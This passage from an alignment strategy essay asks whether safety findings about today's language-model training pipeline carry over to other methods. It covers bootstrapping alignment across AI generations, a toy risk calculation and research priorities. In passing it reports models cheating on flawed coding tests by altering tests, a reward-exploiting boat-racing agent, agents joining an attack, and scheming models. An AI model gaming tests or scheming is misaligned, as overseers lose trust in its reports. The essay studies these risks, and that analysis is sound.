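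Shah and colleagues' plan could become inadequate even without a paradigm shift. It doesn't try to deal directly with an AI that forms new concepts while it works and changes its goals as a result. They think current models reason too weakly at run time to do this, and that stronger reasoning of the necessary kind may require a significant change of architecture. But an AI with that ability could still fit their definition of the current paradigm.

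### Passing the recipe on

For AI far beyond human ability, Shah and colleagues expect to rely on "bootstrapping", in which already aligned AI systems help to align their successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes how this might work. Developers first train an agent to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a person 12 months. They then ask it to build an agent they can trust with 24-month tasks.

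The weaker agent can supervise the stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks. For instance, it could set forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers. The stronger agent then builds its own successor, and so on. Each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one, and the amount of work that AI can put into oversight grows with its abilities.

A commenter objected that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, where someone can at least check whether it altered the tests. Checking whether alignment research is sound is much harder. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each handover had a 98% chance of preserving what matters, twenty in a row would have a 67% chance. The essay claims only that the process could plausibly correct itself instead, with partly aligned AI building better-aligned AI.

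The plan also needs each generation to resemble the one before. Developers can teach instruction following with fairly few examples because, according to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a pretrained model already has the concept. A successor that never learned from human text wouldn't have it, so this approach would fail at that handover. The older AI might still help research a new approach, but in *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes argues that AI help with supervising AI is unlikely to solve the problem after a change of method.

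### A test for whether a finding carries over

Byrnes's objection suggests a way to test whether a finding carries over to another training method. We can identify the mechanism behind the finding and the stage of training that produces it, then check whether the other method has that stage. For example, the other method could be the one Byrnes fears, in which an agent learns from reward and never imitates human text.

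The finding that models learn to cheat on flawed coding tests should carry over to such an agent, because the cheating comes from RL on a flawed reward and the agent's training also consists of RL. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which learned without any human text, has already exploited a flawed reward.

By contrast, the benefit that Tice and colleagues got from adding documents about well-behaved AI shouldn't carry over. It comes from imitation in pretraining, which the other agent doesn't have. The agent could read the same documents later, but it would learn only what people expect of an AI and might have no reason to comply.

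The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack would carry over if they joined in because RL had rewarded helping the group, but not if they were acting like the loyal teammates in human stories, which they learned from in pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which explanation is right, or whether both are.

Even when the other method has the relevant stage, the size of the effect may not carry over. RL on a language model starts from human-like behaviour, while RL on random weights doesn't, so the same flaw in a reward could lead to cheating far more often in one than in the other.

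Evidence that something bad didn't happen needs extra care. A model may fail to scheme only because it can't plan far enough ahead. In that case, its behavior gives no reason to expect the same of a more capable model, even one trained the same way.

A language model with continual learning still goes through every stage of the current training pipeline, so all three findings should apply to it at release. Learning after release is a further stage of training, which may strengthen or weaken any of them.

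### What reassurance about one method is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether evidence carries over. All its inputs are invented. Suppose there is an even chance that the pipeline or some other method produces the first transformative AI, which is close to the 48% in the two-route model. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the pipeline gets there first and 20% otherwise. With $q$ as the pipeline's chance of being first, and $r_P$ and $r_O$ as the two risks, the total risk is

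$$R = q\,r_P + (1-q)\,r_O = 0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 12.5\%$$

| Effect of new evidence | Pipeline risk | Other method's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Halves the pipeline risk | 2.5% | 20% | 11.25% |
| Removes the pipeline risk | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Halves the pipeline risk and carries over in part | 2.5% | 15% | 8.75% |

Proof that the pipeline was perfectly safe would lower the total risk by less than the partly transferable evidence in the last row does. Two thirds of that row's reduction comes from the other method, although its risk falls by only a quarter.

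The table keeps each route's chance of being first fixed. Ruthenis would object to that, because he thinks the good behaviour of language models is a sign that they can't become AGI. Suppose the evidence halves the pipeline risk but also lowers the pipeline's chance of being first from 50% to 40%. The total risk is then 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 13%, so good news about language models has raised it slightly, from 12.5%. Few optimists would accept that inference, but it shows why Ruthenis can agree with them about current models and still expect disaster.

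### Choosing what to work on

With the same inputs, removing a tenth of the pipeline risk lowers the total by 0.25 percentage points, and removing a tenth of the other method's risk lowers it by 1 point. Work on the other method is therefore the better choice unless the same effort on the pipeline removes more than four times as large a share of its risk. It may well do so, because researchers can test ideas on real language models now, while people preparing for an unknown algorithm have to guess what it will be like.

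The factor of four comes from the invented risks. If both methods were equally dangerous, work on each would be equally valuable at equal tractability (how much of a problem a given effort solves). An argument for work on an unfamiliar method therefore needs reasons to think the method is likely and dangerous, since anyone can imagine a method with a 90% risk.

The case for pipeline work also depends on when transformative AI arrives. In the two-route model, the pipeline accounted for 66% of arrivals within five years and 28% of later ones. With the same risks, pipeline work has to be about twice as tractable to be the better choice for early arrivals, and about ten times as tractable for later ones. Work that matters only for a later arrival can often wait, and the people who do it then will know more and have better AI to help them. But if Byrnes is right about takeoff, researchers who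 wait until they can see the new method will have almost no time left.

Theory that assumes no particular training method could help in both cases. If it removed a tenth of both risks, the total would fall by 1.25 points, five times as much as if a tenth of the pipeline risk alone were removed. But a result that strong would be hard to get. The power-seeking theorems, for example, apply to a huge range of agents but can't predict which goals a given training method will produce. Ruthenis thinks only a formal theory of how AGI thinks, or the study of a real AGI, can settle who is right about its dangers. Shah and colleagues exclude agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and choose, from their plan because it doesn't fit into current AI development, but they still consider it worth funding as a longer-term bet.

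Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the effort. Suppose work on the pipeline is six times as tractable as work on the other method. If results grew in proportion to the number of researchers, the best split would put everybody on the pipeline. But the first researchers usually take the best projects. If doubling a team's results takes four times as many researchers, the best split puts about 69% of researchers on the pipeline and 31% on the other method.

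Some research on today's training pipeline would also help with other methods. Better documents about well-behaved AI would help only with models that learn by imitation, while tests that are harder to cheat would help wherever developers train with rewards. Suppose another method carries four times as much risk as the pipeline, and each project removes a tenth of the pipeline risk. If the work on tests also removes a fortieth of the other method's risk, it reduces total risk by twice as much as the work on documents.

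Governments can prepare in ways that depend less on how transformative AI is built. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be valuable whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a fundamentally different paradigm. These include technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They should stay useful longer than preparations for a single architecture, though testers would still need new procedures for a system that keeps learning.

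Sarma and colleagues also discuss the common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any precautionary spending, and that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems. The same warning applies to spending on speculative training methods.

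They advise decision-makers to agree in advance on observations that would make them reassess their plans. Their examples include AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They don't want these observations to trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed remarkable milestones without dramatic changes in policy, and people disagree about what a milestone means even as AI passes it.

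Their list of things to monitor covers reasoning, automation of research, economic effects, spending on compute and dangerous capabilities, but not how developers train the models. Two obvious additions would be a competitive model that had never learned from human data and a widely used model whose weights keep changing after release. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested preparing a catalogue of the ways AGI might work, with a safety rating and the most promising alignment proposals for each. If researchers also recorded which current findings should carry over to each entry, they could quickly tell which experiments to repeat after a change of method.
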